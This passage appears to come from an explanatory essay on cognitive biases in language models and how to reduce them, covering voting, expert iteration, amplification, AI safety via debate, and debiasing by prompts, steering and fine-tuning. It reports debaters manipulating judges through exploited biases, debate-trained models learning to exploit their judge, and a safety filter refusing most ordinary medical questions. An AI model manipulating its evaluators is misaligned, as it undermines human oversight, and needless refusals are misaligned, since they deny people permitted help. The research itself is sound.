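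Reasoning also differs from a vote because each step depends on earlier ones, so a long chain of unchecked steps is less reliable than its individual steps. If a solution takes 20 steps, each with a 95% chance of being right, and any wrong step spoils the result, the chance of success is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

Slow reasoning can be more reliable than the quick judgements it is built from when it includes checking, because an error is often easier to detect than to avoid. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. A model that can't solve the equation for the ball's price may still be able to test the answer "10 cents". The bat would then cost $1.10, and the two together $1.20, which is too much.

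Suppose that a check rejects a share *c* of wrong steps and a share *f* of right ones, and that the model repeats a rejected step until an attempt passes. If the attempts are independent, the check multiplies the odds that a step is right by

(1 − *f*)/(1 − *c*).

Suppose a model has a 95% chance of getting each of 20 steps right, and a check accepts 90% of correct steps and 10% of wrong ones. If the model retries each rejected step until one passes, and errors are independent, the odds that a step is right rise from 19 to 1 to 171 to 1. The chance that all 20 steps are right rises from 36% to 89%. The model needs only about 16% more attempts, plus the checks themselves.

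Checking each step helps only if the check rejects wrong steps more often than right ones, and a biased model may not do this when it checks its own work. If the check passes every wrong step because the step looks right, and still rejects 10% of the right steps, the chance of success falls to 32%. The model that Shen and Yao tested had this problem, since it rarely chose a correct earlier answer over its wrong final one.

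*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used voting to correct each step of a very long chain. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or just over a million. In earlier experiments, language models had gone wrong after a few hundred moves at most.

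The researchers asked for one move at a time and included only the information needed for that move. They repeated each request until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other, and discarded responses with warning signs such as a faulty format. The system completed the puzzle without a single error, using fairly small models with no special training in reasoning. If a step has only one plausible wrong answer and the model is right with probability *p*, the right answer wins the vote with a probability of

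1/(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*).

If *p* is 99% and *k* is 4, a vote fails about once in 96 million steps, so the chance of completing the whole puzzle is about 99%.

This is strong evidence that a slow process can be far more reliable than the quick judgements inside it. But the researchers supplied the division into steps, and each step was a mechanical move with no tempting wrong answer. The method removes random slips, but it depends on the right answer being the most likely one at every step. If a wrong answer had a 55% chance at some step, requiring a lead of three votes would raise its chance of winning to 65%.

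### Search that trains intuition

A slow process can also improve the quick judgements that it uses. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, did this for Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with stones. They compared a network that picks moves at once to System 1, and a search that looks ahead to System 2. Their method, expert iteration, repeats four steps:

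1. The network plays games against itself to produce a variety of positions.
2. In each position, the search simulates thousands of games and chooses the move that it has explored most.
3. Training adjusts the network to predict the search's choices.
4. The search uses the improved network to decide which moves to explore first.

The third step is distillation, which means training a fast model to directly give the answers that a slower process reached. In an early test, a network trained to imitate a plain search played about as well as the search, winning 87 of 162 games against it without looking ahead. When the search used this network as a guide, it beat the plain search in 97% of games. Doubling the plain search's simulations gave it a win rate of only 56%. The final program won 75.3% of games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion program, when both used the same number of simulations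 per move.

The search can overrule the network because the network's influence fades. In the early version, the search rated each move by its average result in the simulated games, a term that encouraged exploration, and a bonus of

100*p*/(*n* + 1),

where *p* is the probability that the network gives the move and *n* is how often the search has already tried it. For a move with *p* at 50%, the bonus is 50 before the first trial, 0.5 after 99 trials and 0.05 after 999. An anchor that keeps a fixed pull on an estimate behaves quite differently, because further thought doesn't weaken it.

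The rules of Hex, not the network, determine who won each simulated game. Later versions also used the network's estimates of who was winning, but the network had learned to make those estimates from the results of finished games. AlphaGo Zero, which used an independently developed version of the method, outperformed the earlier AlphaGo program at Go without learning from human games.

### Splitting a question

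Most questions have no final score to check an answer against. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification for tasks that people can neither do well nor judge directly. A person splits a question into easier ones, copies of a fast model answer them, and the person combines the answers. Developers then train the model to give the combined answer in one step, and the person uses the improved model on harder questions.

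For example, a person comparing two designs for a transit system might ask about each design's cost, usefulness and risks. The cost question could split further into construction, maintenance and disruption. The person also decides how to weigh money against convenience, and the model learns to imitate these value judgements as well as the factual ones. The training uses no external score, which Christiano and colleagues identify as the main difference from expert iteration.

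The method was tested on five artificial tasks, with a simple program instead of a person splitting the questions. In one task, the model had to work out where an item ends up after the same shuffle of 64 items is repeated up to 63 times. The program used the fact that 2*k* shuffles are *k* shuffles followed by *k* more. The model learned all five tasks nearly as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program, compared with tens of millions of solved examples for ordinary training.

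On the shuffling task, the fast model was always less accurate than the combined system it imitated, and the combined system lost a little accuracy with each extra level of splitting. Such losses could add up. If a model is right 99% of the time and each harder question needs two answers from the level below, accuracy would be 98% one level up and 72% five levels up if no errors were corrected. The losses in the experiment were much smaller, but the program never split a question badly and the tasks contained no tempting errors. So the experiment shows that the training process can work, but it didn't test whether the process resists human biases.

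### How a shared bias can grow

Splitting a question into parts can protect against a bias that comes from its wording. If the marketing manager's question about an 87% budget share is split into several questions about customers and prices, the copies of the model can answer them without being given that number. But splitting can't remove a bias that affects every part. If an estimate is the product of five quantities and the model overestimates each by 20%, the result is 1.2⁵, or about 2.5, times the true value.

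Distillation can make this worse over several rounds. Suppose that a model answers a question with two options 11 times, and developers train it to reproduce the majority answer as often as the vote gives it. They then repeat the process with the new model. The voting formula gives these error rates for two questions:

| | Question A | Question B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 40% | 55% |
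| After one round | 25% | 63% |
| After two rounds | 3% | 82% |
| After three rounds | almost 0% | 99% |

The same procedure removes one error and makes the other nearly universal. The model becomes more consistent in both cases, so nothing inside the procedure distinguishes them. Glickman and Sharot saw a bias strengthen in the same way when their network learned from slightly biased people.

The finished model also gives its answer without the steps behind it, so a reader can't trace the mistake. Iterated amplification deliberately discards the division into smaller questions after training, and the model may reach its answers in a completely different way. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which the person and the current model both keep examining the model as it changes. These checks could catch new faults but are unlikely to catch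 a bias that the person and the model share.

### Debate and the biased judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two models to argue against each other before a human judge, with each model rewarded for winning. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, the best strategy would be to tell the truth.

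A debate about prime numbers shows how a weak judge might settle a question that is too large to check directly. One debater claims that there are 78,498 primes below a million, and must also state how many are in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too. The opponent points to that half, the first debater divides it again, and after about 20 divisions they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to check some additions and test whether that number is prime.

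More generally, Irving and colleagues showed that with perfect debaters, a judge limited to fairly quick computations could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Their argument assumed that the honest debater could carry out enormously long computations. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents versions of debate that need far less work from the honest debater.

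Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which an image classifier judged handwritten digits from only six pixels. With random pixels, it identified 59.4% of the digits correctly. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to commit to one false answer in advance, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. The judge's original errors were spread fairly widely over the digits, but the successful lies were concentrated on 8 and 9. So debate had removed most of the scattered errors and left a few systematic weaknesses.

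A debater can search for the judge's weaknesses. Suppose a judge is wrong about only 1 statement in 100. If a liar can choose among 100 independent lines of argument, the chance that at least one ends in a statement the judge gets wrong is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Irving and colleagues considered belief bias a particular danger because a judge may accept a false claim that fits their existing beliefs, whatever the other side argues. They suggested using several judges, giving more weight to better ones, or training people to judge.

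*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on judges who already had beliefs about the topic. About half of the 507 participants began with a false belief about an unfamiliar technology. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy on two-option questions from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one answer, accuracy didn't improve.

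So debate can correct false beliefs in people, although an accuracy of 57.6% is not much better than guessing. When the judges' verdicts were combined in votes weighted by their confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. The voting formula predicts this improvement when individual judges are right more often than wrong and don't all make the same mistakes.

Debate was less reliable with language models as judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, but the drop was not statistically significant. When Carro and colleagues instructed models to hold a false belief, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2%, but it strengthened the false belief in Claude Sonnet 4, whose accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1%.

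Discussion among seven different judges raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, while discussion among seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 gave no improvement. But model judges from different companies are not necessarily independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that their errors were about as correlated as those of judges from the same company.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether debaters could exploit human biases. Its 369 participants read debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most debates, one side used anchoring, jargon, logical fallacies or extra length, while the evidence in the story stayed the same. These techniques moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not it was right.

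None of the four techniques had a statistically reliable effect by itself. The researchers had kept only manipulated debates that changed the verdict of at least one language model, so other manipulated debates might have had a smaller effect. Participants were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Differences between the stories may explain some of that gap, because there were only four stories, and the truthful side always spoke first in two and second in the other two.

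The debaters in this experiment used the techniques because the researchers told them to, but training might teach models to find such techniques themselves. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which training through debate improved accuracy in mathematics but also taught the debaters to exploit the model that judged them.

### Checks from outside

A procedure can escape a bias shared by the quick judgements it is built from if something without that bias can reject a wrong answer. In Hex, this is the result of the game. In mathematics, it can be a program that checks each line of a proof, and in science it can be a measurement. Irving and colleagues describe AlphaZero, a program that learned games by playing against itself, as a form of debate in which the rules of Go replace the human judge. The final score doesn't depend on what the players believe, even if both strongly prefer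 a bad move.

A check corrects only what it tests. The models that Gupta and colleagues studied were usually easier to sway with misleading cues after they were trained on answers that a program could verify. The program checked whether an answer was right, but not whether the model would stick to it.

A known answer to one question may also fail to correct the estimate for the next. Fortuna and Bertalanič used questions with known answers to fit a simple correction to their models' estimates. On new questions, the correction removed the overall bias *b* but left the much larger errors that varied from question to question. To correct those, a check would have to provide information about each question.

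Outside checks are also scarce where human biases cause the most dispute. The eventual sale price of a used car gives some evidence of its value, and the marketing manager could run a trial in several towns to measure what her advertising earned. But no measurement can settle whether causing a death is worse than allowing one, and a model that gives the same verdict under every wording could still have the omission bias of the people it learned from.

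## Which methods make a model's reasoning more resistant to bias?

Few answers to everyday questions can be checked against an outside source, so researchers have also tried to make models harder to sway. Most of their tests add a misleading cue to a question with a known answer and measure how much accuracy a remedy restores. A good remedy should also work on biases that nobody anticipated, without worsening answers to ordinary questions.

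### Warnings and second thoughts

The simplest remedy is a sentence telling the model to beware of bias. Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2025) compared this with several other methods in *Cognitive Debiasing Large Language Models for Decision-Making*, using questions about medicine, finance and law. They put up to three cues in the prompt, each favouring the wrong answer. One was a claim that 70% of all the questions had that answer, another a claim that most people thought it was correct, and the third a threat of severe punishment for wrongly choosing the other answer. The table shows how many of 100 yes-or-no questions about medical research GPT-4o got right.

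| Method | No cue | 70% claim | Majority view | Punishment | All three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged prompt | 94 | 62 | 63 | 4 | 0 |
| General warning | 90 | 69 | 90 | 14 | 0 |
| Examples of biased and unbiased answers | 78 | 42 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Discussion among three agents | 96 | 70 | 33 | 22 | 0 |
| Rewriting in one step | 69 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 77 |
| Detecting, naming and removing the bias | 91 | 90 | 91 | 90 | 88 |

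A model that guessed would get about 50 of these questions right, so scores of 4 and 0 mean that the cues determined the answers almost completely. The warning largely cancelled the effect of the claim about the majority view, but it did little to reduce the effect of the threat of punishment and nothing to reduce the effect of all three cues together.

More specific warnings can work better. Schmidgall, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing cognitive bias in medical language models*, added a misleading sentence to each of 1,273 questions from the US medical licensing exam. The models had to reply with a single letter, so they couldn't write out their reasoning. GPT-4 got 72.7% right without a cue, and 62.7% when the prompt claimed that doctors most often diagnosed a particular wrong condition. A warning about this kind of mistake raised its score to 72.0%. But GPT-3.5 and Mixtral,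 an open model, improved only slightly. The researchers had also matched each warning to the cue, which a user can't do without knowing which bias is present.

Newer models differ greatly in how much help they need with these medical cues. According to *HALF* (2025), the cues lowered o4-mini's accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points on average, from 92.5%. The claim about what doctors most often diagnose lowered DeepSeek V3's accuracy by 25 points. Knipper and colleagues also found that the choice of model could matter more than the prompt. In their survey, larger models reduced biased answers by up to 39.5%, and more detailed prompts reduced them by up to 14.9%.

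Warnings can also make some biases worse. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested debiasing instructions, such as one to think carefully and rely only on objective facts, on GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. The instructions worked well against a tendency to choose the first option, raising a score for ignoring the order of the options by 40.5%. But they made judgement biases, which included anchoring, slightly worse. The models' answers to the biased questions matched their answers to the neutral versions 4.4% less often. This may be because a model can easily follow an instruction to ignore the order of the options but has no simple way to measure how far an anchor has moved its estimate.

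Another approach is to question the model after it has answered. *Could you be wrong* (2025) proposes a prompt of this kind, borrowed from research on improving human decisions. Such questioning risks making the model abandon correct answers. When Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 "Are you sure?" after it had answered correctly, it changed its answer half the time (*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*). If a model that was right on 70% of questions did this, it would lose 35 percentage points, more than the 30 it could gain by correcting every wrong answer. GPT-3.5 is an old model and a different wording might do less damage, but because the losses can outweigh the gains, a test of this approach has to include answers that were right to begin with.

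### Rewriting the question

A program can try to remove a biasing cue instead of asking the model to resist it. In self-help, a method Echterhoff and colleagues proposed in 2024, the model rewrites the question without its biasing material and then answers the new version. Lyu and colleagues divided this into three steps. The model checks each sentence for possible bias, names the bias and gives its reasons, and then rewrites the prompt while keeping the task the same. It repeats these steps until it finds no more bias, and leaves the prompt unchanged if it finds none at the start.

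Lyu and colleagues didn't test anchoring, but the marketing manager's budget question shows how the method would work. Ideally, the model would flag the sentence about whether she intends to allocate more than 87%, identify it as an anchor because nothing in the description supports that number, and delete it. That would leave the control version, and the average answer in the earlier invented example would fall from 60% back to 42%.

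Deleting the anchor is a more complete remedy than asking the model to reason for longer, which may improve its estimate without reducing the anchor's effect. Kraishan's instruction to restate every number also leaves the anchor in the prompt, and it moved DeepSeek-V3 in the wrong direction. But deletion is safe only if the number is irrelevant. If the prompt also said that the company had capped social media spending at 50%, removing that number could lead to an answer the manager isn't allowed to choose.

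One-step rewriting did badly on questions without a cue. GPT-4o's score on the medical ones fell from 94 to 69. In one of Lyu and colleagues' finance examples, the model was originally asked to classify a statement about trade deficits as describing an expansionary or contractionary economic phenomenon. In the rewritten prompt, it was asked for "insight" into the effects of trade deficits, and it gave the wrong classification. In another example, which had all three cues, the rewritten prompt included an instruction not to fear punishment but kept the claim about what most people believed.

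Whether rewriting is worthwhile depends on how many questions contain a bias. Suppose that a share *s* of questions contain the 70% claim and the rest contain no cue. One-step rewriting gains 28 points on the first kind (from 62 to 90) and loses 25 on the second, so it improves overall accuracy only if

28*s* > 25(1 − *s*), or *s* > 25/53,

which is about 47%. The three-step method loses only 3 points on questions without a cue, so it pays off once about 10% of questions contain the claim. The averages that Lyu and colleagues report give questions without a cue a weight of just one fifth, which favours rewriting if most real questions are harmless.

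The three-step method also depends on how well the model recognises bias. With GPT-3.5, it lowered accuracy on questions without a cue by between 13 and 17 percentage points in all three fields. With GPT-4o, accuracy did not fall on the finance and law questions. The method also needs more computation, because even a question without a cue takes at least two calls to the model, one to check the prompt and one to answer it. Three full rounds of checking, naming and rewriting would take ten calls, including the answer.

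### Worked examples

Showing a model solved examples of similar problems can improve its answers without changing the question or the network. Hagendorff and colleagues put up to 49 solved problems of the same type before each new one, and davinci-003 learned to give correct immediate answers to reflection problems. It needed far more examples for some types of problem than for others.

The different speeds suggest that the model was learning formulas and not a general habit of caution. A formula solves every problem of each type:

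| Type of problem | Formula for the answer | Examples given | Accuracy reached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machines and widgets | Repeat the time stated in the question | 2 | 92% |
| Doubling lily pads | Total time − 1 | 7 | 92% |
| Bat and ball | (Total price − stated difference)/2 | 30 | about 78% |

The model needed more examples as the formula became more complicated. There would be less reason to expect this pattern if the model had learned to distrust its first answer. Hagendorff and colleagues describe the result as improved intuition, which may still be accurate, since people also develop quick, reliable judgement by practising on similar problems.

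Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by following the examples with a problem that looks the same but has no trap. For example, if a potato and a camera cost $1.40 together and the potato costs $1, the camera costs 40 cents. A model that had only learned the formula would subtract, halve the result and answer 20 cents. This is the opposite of the intuitive error, which is to subtract without halving when halving is needed.

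Showing models examples of biased answers has had very uneven effects. Schmidgall and colleagues gave models a medical question that somebody had answered wrongly because of a misleading cue, and in some tests they also included a correct answer. With one example of a wrong answer, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 67.9% to 74.2% on questions that included the sentence "Recently, there was a patient with similar symptoms", followed by a wrong diagnosis. Other models improved less. Google's PaLM 2 refused to answer more than 94% of the questions that came with examples because its safety filters treated them as requests for medical advice.

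In Lyu and colleagues' tests, examples that contrasted biased with unbiased answers made performance much worse. GPT-4o's accuracy on finance questions without a cue fell from 98% to 32%, and its score on medical questions with the majority cue fell from 63 to 7. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to the amount of extra text, which changes the prompt so much that the model loses track of the question. Even when examples help, the improvement lasts only while they remain in the prompt, because they don't change the model's weights.

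### Changing the network's activity

Activation steering changes a model's internal activity while it answers. At each layer, the network represents the text it has processed as a long list of numbers. Researchers run the network on many pairs of prompts, one that encourages a biased shortcut and one that discourages it, and calculate the average difference between the two lists. Call this difference *v*. When the model answers a new question, a program changes its list *h* to

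*h*′ = *h* − *αv*,

where *α* sets the strength of the change. In a toy network with only two numbers per layer, the averages might be (2.0, 1.0) for the prompts that encourage the shortcut and (1.5, 1.2) for the others, so *v* is (0.5, −0.2). With *α* at 2, the program would change a state of (2.1, 0.9) to (1.1, 1.3).

Huang and colleagues first tried to find such differences by comparing prompts with and without a debiasing instruction. A simple classifier could tell the two apart from the network's activity more than 99% of the time, even in the early layers, but it was detecting the instruction, which only one prompt contained. So they wrote new pairs in which both prompts described a shortcut, one recommending it and the other questioning it. Classifiers still told them apart 97.8% of the time on average. This is better evidence, but the classifiers may have detected the prompts' opposite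 advice rather than any bias in the model's judgement.

Steering cut the share of biased answers by 26% to 32%. The cost depended on the model and the bias:

| Target of the steering | Average fall in bias, both models | Change in Qwen's score on other tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judgement, such as anchoring | 27.9% | −19.0 points |
| Presentation, such as the order of two products | 28.4% | −10.8 points |
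| Social stereotypes | 29.7% | −0.3 points |
| Choosing the first option | 26.0% | −1.1 points |

Llama lost less than one point on average across the same 25 tests of medicine, reasoning, safety and other abilities. Qwen lost much more when steered for the first two kinds of bias, probably because it needed much stronger steering for them.

It is doubtful whether the steering acted on bias specifically. When Huang and colleagues replaced *v* with random directions, bias also fell, and the learned directions reduced it by only 1.6% more. A direction learned from one kind of bias also worked about as well on the others. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the directions capture something general about bias, but a simpler explanation is that almost any disturbance of the network disrupts its usual patterns of answering, including biased ones. They also tried 93 combinations of strength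 and layer for each model, with 100 examples for each kind of bias, so the best combinations may have done well partly by chance.

*Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions* (2026) applied steering to conversations about mental health, where the wording of a message can change the kind of reply a model gives. Moderate steering reduced one such change in several models, especially Mistral-7B and a small Qwen model, but had little effect on others. Classifiers trained on some framings could partly detect framings absent from their training data, so the internal pattern was not entirely specific to one wording.

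Steering affects a model only on the runs where it is applied. It also requires access to the network's internal activity, which users of commercial models such as Claude don't have. Each model needs its own steering directions. In *CogBias*, classifiers trained on Llama did no better than chance on Qwen, and vice versa.

### Training for consistent answers

Fine-tuning can build resistance to bias into a model's weights. Chua and colleagues developed a method that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. They asked GPT-3.5 questions without any biasing cue and saved its chains of thought and answers. They then added a suggestion from the user to each question, such as a remark that option B might be right, and trained the model on thousands of these examples to respond with its original reasoning.

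The suggested option was chosen at random, so it was sometimes correct. If it had always been wrong, the model could have learned to reject whatever the user suggested, which would be another bias. Chua and colleagues also mixed in ordinary instructions and responses to preserve the model's general abilities.

They trained the model on only this kind of cue and tested it on eight others, using new sets of questions. To check whether extra training alone would help, they trained a control model on its own answers to questions without cues. The figures measure how much more often a model chose a particular wrong answer when a cue pointed to it. For "Are you sure?" and the order of two texts, the figures measure how often the model changed its answer.

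| Cue | Before training | Control | Consistency training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| Prompt includes the same question with a wrong answer | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| Black square marks a wrong option | 52% | 34% | 21% |
| Irrelevant fact mentions a wrong option | 14% | 12% | 6% |
| Model has to explain a wrong answer it apparently gave | 33% | 32% | 25% |
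| A good bet turns out badly, or the reverse | 34% | 33% | 25% |
| Prompt includes an argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Two texts to compare appear in a different order | 51% | 48% | 49% |

Biased reasoning fell by 86% on the cue used in training and by an average of 37% on other cues. In the control model, it fell by 12% on those other cues, so extra training accounts for part of the gain. Varied training examples also helped, since the average reduction on the other cues was only 20% when Chua and colleagues used a single wording of the suggestion instead of many paraphrases.

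This is encouraging evidence of transfer, because a black square is a very different cue from a user's opinion, but the failures suggest that the transfer is limited. Chua and colleagues point out that changing the order of two texts adds no sentence for the model to ignore. They also suspect that a wrong argument works differently from the other cues, because the model copies the argument's faulty steps. The method may therefore teach a model to disregard certain kinds of text without improving how it weighs evidence.

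Training a model to give the same answer with and without a biasing cue rewards only consistency, so it can't correct an error the model already makes without the cue. For example, if the model answers the bat-and-ball problem by saying that the ball costs 10 cents, training will teach it to keep saying so even when someone suggests the correct answer, 5 cents.

The same problem would arise if developers used reinforcement learning to penalise different answers to equivalent questions. A model could avoid every penalty on budget questions by choosing 50% for every product and market. The reward would also have to depend on the quality of the answer, which is hard to check for this kind of judgement.

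The effects of fine-tuning last from one conversation to the next, unlike those of a warning or a set of examples in a prompt. Gupta and colleagues' results on reinforcement learning suggest that later training could still weaken these effects, so developers would need to retest the finished model even if consistency training had worked earlier.

### Discussion among models

In Lyu and colleagues' tests, discussion among three agents often made results worse, even though one model might notice a bias that another overlooks. When the prompt claimed that most people favoured the wrong answer, discussion cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 63% to 33% on medical questions, from 85% to 55% on legal ones and from 87% to 72% in finance. On medical questions without a biasing cue, the agents did slightly better than a single model, so they could discuss a question competently.

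All the agents received the same misleading prompt, so they were likely to share the error. Discussion may even make the supposed majority view more persuasive, because once one agent accepts it, the others see an actual agent agreeing with it.

Discussion gave different results with other cues. On legal questions with the 70% claim, it raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 52% to 74%. Results were just as unpredictable when a single model criticised and revised its own answers. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 19% to 49% on finance questions with all three cues, but cut GPT-3.5's from 61% to 23% on medical questions with the threat of punishment.

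Giving the agents different information might be more useful than adding more of them. For example, a program could remove the user's opinion from one agent's copy of the question. The group would then have at least one answer that the opinion hadn't influenced, although the other agents' arguments could still lead that agent to change its answer.

### Resistance or overcorrection?

A model that has learned to contradict a cue can look as if it has learned to ignore the cue. Lyu and colleagues, Schmidgall and colleagues, and Chua and colleagues all measured resistance with cues that favoured wrong answers. On a yes-or-no question, a model that always contradicted such a cue would score 100% without using any knowledge of the subject. To detect this, researchers would also need cues that favour the right answer. The figures below are invented.

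| Model | No suggestion | Right answer suggested | Wrong answer suggested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follows suggestions | 70% | 90% | 45% |
| Ignores suggestions | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Opposes suggestions | 70% | 50% | 80% |

A test that used only wrong suggestions would rank the last model highest. Schmidgall and colleagues' results may contain weak evidence of this. With the negative example, GPT-4 scored 74.2% on questions that mentioned a recent patient with a different condition, slightly above the 72.7% it scored on questions with no cue. The difference is only about 19 questions out of 1,273, so it could be chance, or the example may have helped with medical questions in general.

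Some cues would also be worth using if they were true. Suppose a model starts by assuming that answers A and B are equally likely and, after considering the question, thinks A is 60% likely. If it then learns that B is the answer to 70% of such questions, the odds of A become (0.6/0.4) × (0.3/0.7), or about 0.64 to 1, and it should switch to B. Ignoring the 70% figure would repeat the mistake of the people who disregarded the numbers of engineers and lawyers. A remedy that always deletes such statements would do well in Lyu and colleagues' test, where the cue was misleading, but badly wherever the figure was accurate.

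Kraishan recommends testing models separately for each bias and each direction of error. Testing remedies this way would also be sensible, because an average over many biases could hide that a remedy had removed one bias and reversed another.

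## Does a less biased model judge better?

Removing a bias improves a model's judgement only if the bias was a fault, and psychologists have argued for decades about how many of the classic biases are faults. Tversky and Kahneman judged people by the standards of logic, probability theory and consistent choice. Their critics reply that these standards are too narrow, or that they ignore the effort needed to meet them. Language models complicate the dispute because the arguments that excuse biases in people may not apply to machines.

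### Linda the bank teller

The conjunction fallacy is the most disputed case. In 1983 Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, a single, outspoken and very bright 31-year-old who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice as a student. According to *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018), 85% of participants thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller.

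Let *B* stand for being a bank teller and *F* for being active in the feminist movement. Every bank teller either is or isn't a feminist, so

P(*B*) = P(*B* and *F*) + P(*B* and not *F*).

The last term can't be negative, so P(*B* and *F*) can never exceed P(*B*). Suppose that 20 in 1,000 women like Linda are bank tellers and 16 of those are feminists. The probabilities are then 2% for "bank teller" and 1.6% for "feminist bank teller".

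One defence of the popular answer is that people understand the options differently. If a café offers "coffee" and "coffee with milk", most customers take the first to mean black coffee. Participants may have taken "bank teller" to mean "bank teller and not a feminist". They would then be comparing 16 feminist bank tellers with 4 who are not feminists, and the popular answer would be correct.

Tversky and Kahneman tested this by changing the first option to a bank teller "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". The error rate fell, but only to 57%. If the two groups were comparable, the misreading would account for about a third of the original errors. The original list, which Rapaport (2007) reproduces in *Introduction to Cognitive Science*, also had eight statements, including one about working in a bookstore and taking yoga classes, so the contrast between the two bank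 tellers is less obvious than when they are the only options.

Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, trace the misunderstanding to the word "probability". In everyday speech it can mean plausibility, or how well the evidence supports a story. Under the mathematical meaning, the description of Linda doesn't affect which of the two options is more probable. But listeners normally assume a speaker includes information for a reason, so they look for a meaning that makes the description relevant.

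When they asked 18 students to explain "probability" to someone who didn't know the word, only 7 of the 39 explanations were mathematical. Of the 15 students who had broken the conjunction rule, 12 gave no mathematical explanation at all. Hertwig and Gigerenzer then varied the task:

| Task | Participants | Broke the rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rank the statements by probability | 24 | 88% |
| First rate how typical Linda is of each group, then rank | 22 | 59% |
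| Rank while thinking aloud | 22 | 82% |
| Rate typicality, then rank, while thinking aloud | 22 | 27% |
| Estimate how many of 200 women fit each statement | 20 | 0% |

Rating typicality first gave the description a purpose, so participants no longer needed to interpret "probable" in an unusual way to make sense of the description. They could hardly interpret the question about 200 women as anything but a request for a count.

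The zero in the last row overstates the effect of wording, because that task also asked for estimates instead of ranks. Hertwig and Gigerenzer attribute about 30 points of the usual 70-point difference to this change. They also mention an earlier study in which 81% of participants broke the rule in a frequency version, though that version may have asked for percentages. The students explained "probability" only after they had ranked the statements, so some may have been justifying their ranking.

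Another defence is that people may not read "and" as a logical conjunction. A hall full of "parents and teachers" contains many people who are only one or the other, so that group is larger than the group of teachers. Hertwig, Benz and Krauss (2008) reported that many people who broke the rule had not understood "and" in its logical sense. Tentori and Crupi (2011), in *On the conjunction fallacy and the meaning of and, yet again*, dispute that this defence is tenable in theory.

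A bet avoids most of these ambiguities. A £10 bet that Linda is a bank teller pays out whenever a £10 bet that she is a feminist bank teller does, and it also pays out if she is a bank teller but not a feminist. Anyone who understands both bets and would still pay more for the second is making a mistake, whatever "probable" means to them. So the 85% figure probably includes both sensible readings of an odd question and real errors. The fact that 57% still erred under the clearer wording suggests that real errors are common.

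### When ignoring information helps

In *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, Gigerenzer (1991) extends this criticism to overconfidence and the neglect of background frequencies, arguing that most of the supposed errors don't violate probability theory. He has since gone further, arguing that simple rules that ignore some of the available information can predict better than methods that use all of it. This view is called ecological rationality, and its proponents judge a rule of thumb by how well it works in the environment where people use it.

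The mathematics behind the claim is that, apart from unavoidable noise, a prediction's expected squared error is its bias squared plus its variance. In an invented example, a buyer has three recent sale prices for a model of used car. Single prices scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of £1,500, so their average has no bias and a typical error of 1,500/√3, or £866. Another buyer takes the midpoint between that average and a standard guess for cars of this age, which is £800 too high. This halves the scatter to £433 but adds a bias of £400. The typical error is now

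√(400² + 433²) = £589.

The biased rule is more accurate here because three prices are too few to rely on. With 100 prices, the plain average has a typical error of £150, compared with £407 for the biased rule.

"Bias" here means a predictor's average error, which is narrower than a departure from a norm of good judgement. The example shows that removing a bias can make predictions worse, but only when data are scarce.

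### The price of thinking

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, start from another limit. Thinking takes time and effort that a person could spend on something else, so they define the best heuristic as the one with the highest value of

expected benefit of the result − expected cost of the thinking,

among those that a human brain can carry out. Someone who wants to win at least $5 and has seven gambles to choose from might take the second without looking at the rest, because all of its payoffs are above $5. The choice may not be the best of the seven, but checking five more gambles could cost more than it gains.

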